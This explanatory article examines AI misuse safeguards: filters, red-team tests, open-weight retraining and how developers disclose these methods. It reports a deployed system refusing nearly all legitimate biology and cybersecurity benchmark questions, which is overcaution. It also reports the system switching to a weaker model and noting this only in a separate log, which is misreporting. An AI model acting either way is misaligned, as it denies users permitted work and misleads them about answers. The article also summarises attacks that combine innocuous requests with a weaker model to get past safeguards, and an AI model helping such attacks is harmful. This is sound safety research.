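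*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, the evaluators counted refusals on about 35%. The system had classed science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. It recorded the change only in a separate log, so someone who relied on the final answer could easily have missed that a weaker model had written it.

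These figures make the low over-refusal rates in the table look less reassuring for Fable's users. The trained model declined almost none of the acceptable requests, but Anthropic measured this with the filters off. A biologist in June 2026 would have triggered the filters far more often than the model's own refusals, even though the average user rarely triggered them.

Anthropic has since reduced how much legitimate work its filters block. After the August cut in biology blocks that Constantin reported, the company changed one of its cybersecurity rules for Fable 5.1. The model may now look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have. The filter still blocks some people who examine compiled programs for good reasons. Fable 5.1 also blocked more defensive work than Opus 5, because Anthropic wanted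 a wider margin of safety for a more capable model.

The remaining loss in performance is small on one benchmark of scientific work, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The benchmark also covers unrestricted fields, so a virologist could still lose much more than this average difference.

Filters and vetting also affect privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Fable and Mythos for 30 days to monitor for misuse, which could be a serious obstacle for an organisation that handles confidential records. The company is preparing a version that keeps the data on the customer's own systems and runs automated monitoring there. Until it is ready, some eligible customers can avoid retention.

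Central control leaves users dependent on the provider and on governments. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had to make Mythos 5 unavailable, and it restored access for a set of US organisations only after the US government approved. The power to withdraw a model is valuable if a dangerous flaw turns up, but it is a risk for a hospital that relies on the model to defend its network.

### What the filters miss

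Theory gives a reason to expect that prompt filters will always have gaps. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can work, provided that certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. For such a model, there are harmful prompts that the filter cannot distinguish from harmless ones. In symbols, for any efficient filter,

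|P(block | harmful prompt) − P(block | harmless prompt)| ≈ 0

where the probabilities refer to the particular sets of prompts in the proof. A filter that blocked 90% of these harmful prompts would therefore also block about 90% of the harmless ones.

Intuitively, a filter is useful only if it takes much less computation to run than the model. A prompt can then carry a meaning that the model has enough computation to work out but the filter does not. The paper also describes a setting in which checking the output is intractable, and concludes that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety.

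The theorem shows that such models exist, but not how often anyone could defeat a particular commercial system. A filter with gaps can still stop most attackers. The theorem does give developers a reason to keep training models to refuse harmful requests, since a model that has interpreted a request can use that interpretation to decline it. Anthropic's probe may have a similar advantage over an external filter because it reads the model's internal activity.

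Tests of Fable 5.1 found a more practical gap. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented vulnerabilities. It never obtained a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in ten sessions it collected material through requests that each looked defensive or educational, which Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions ended with a working attack after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

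A filter that judges each conversation separately cannot easily prevent this, because the harm comes from combining harmless pieces. A stricter filter would have to block ordinary programming help. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve similar results on their own, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. That reasoning would be less reassuring if only the strongest model could write the harmless pieces.

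Two other outside tests found fewer problems. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions. Anthropic concludes that defeating its safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. These tests covered cybersecurity and lasted days or weeks, so a well-funded group with more time might do better.

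In a 2023 essay, Narayanan and colleagues called alignment "pointless" against adversaries who can write code or have even a small budget, because they could modify an open model or pay someone to do it. They also cited research showing that customers could fine-tune the safeguards out of closed models. Their argument holds for scams and disinformation, where an older open model is good enough, but it is weaker when the attacker needs a capability that only a hosted model has. A provider can decline to offer fine-tuning for that model, add filters and monitor its use. Refusals make misuse harder still, though they would be inadequate alone.

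### People who have the weights

None of these safeguards protects a model once someone else controls its weights, because that person can remove the filters and access rules and train away the refusals. Modified open-weight models that no longer refuse harmful requests are publicly available. Anyone who stole the weights of Mythos 5.2 could remove its safeguards too, so Anthropic's arrangement also depends on keeping the weights secret.

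A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore ask how dangerous the model would be after a competent attacker retrained it. OpenAI tested this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI removed the model's refusals and then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the model could also browse the web.

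Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its "High" capability level in both fields. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for models at the "High" level. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have slightly increased the capability available in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

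OpenAI assumed that an attacker would remove the refusals, so its argument relied only on the limits of the model's remaining capabilities. This is close to measuring capability within a budget, as defined earlier. The budget was generous, since few attackers have OpenAI's training methods or staff. Testing whether the released model refused harmful requests would have been much less informative.

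The result holds only for a limited time, however, because OpenAI cannot recall the weights and attackers can use better training methods and tools as these appear. A model that fell short of a threshold in 2025 might exceed it with the methods of 2027. Comparison with other open models has a different weakness. If every developer is allowed to release a model slightly more capable than the best one already available, many small steps can add up to a large increase in risk. A fixed limit on capability would prevent this, but it would eventually stop developers from publishing their best models.

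Safety training is still useful in an open-weight model, because many users do not want to modify the model and need the same protection from accidental harm as users of a hosted chatbot. To prevent deliberate misuse, the developer has to make sure that the weights do not contain the dangerous capability, by filtering the training data, using one of the more durable removal methods, or publishing a weaker model.

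Society can also prepare for misuse that developers fail to prevent. Narayanan and colleagues argue that because unaligned models will exist anyway, defenders should protect likely targets, such as social media platforms and software. Giving vetted defenders access to the strongest models can help if they use them to fix flaws before comparable open models appear. Vulnerability to a new pathogen cannot be fixed as quickly, so withholding the capability matters more in biology.

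### What developers disclose about combining methods

Developers increasingly report using both data filtering and safety training, but usually in little detail. OpenAI's 2025 gpt-oss model card is one of the clearer examples. The company reused filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, from the pretraining data. It then used deliberative alignment to teach the models to refuse. The worst-case tests measured the combined result, so they could not show how much the data filter had contributed.

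Anthropic discloses less about the training data of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", followed by post-training based on its constitution, but does not name any subject it filtered out. The company has studied filters for weapons knowledge, in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues. Whatever it removed, Anthropic still judged Mythos 5.1 able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, so it has to rely on safety training, output filters and access rules to control that capability.

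Beam's developers relied on safety training to address most specific harms, while Moonshot filtered cybersecurity data for its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Outsiders will find it hard to compare these choices. A developer that says it filtered its data could have removed anything from spam to most virology text. Outsiders would learn more from the model's scores with and without the data filter, and from how much retraining it took to close the gap. For a hosted model, they would also need the over-refusal rate with the output filters on, since that is the version people use.
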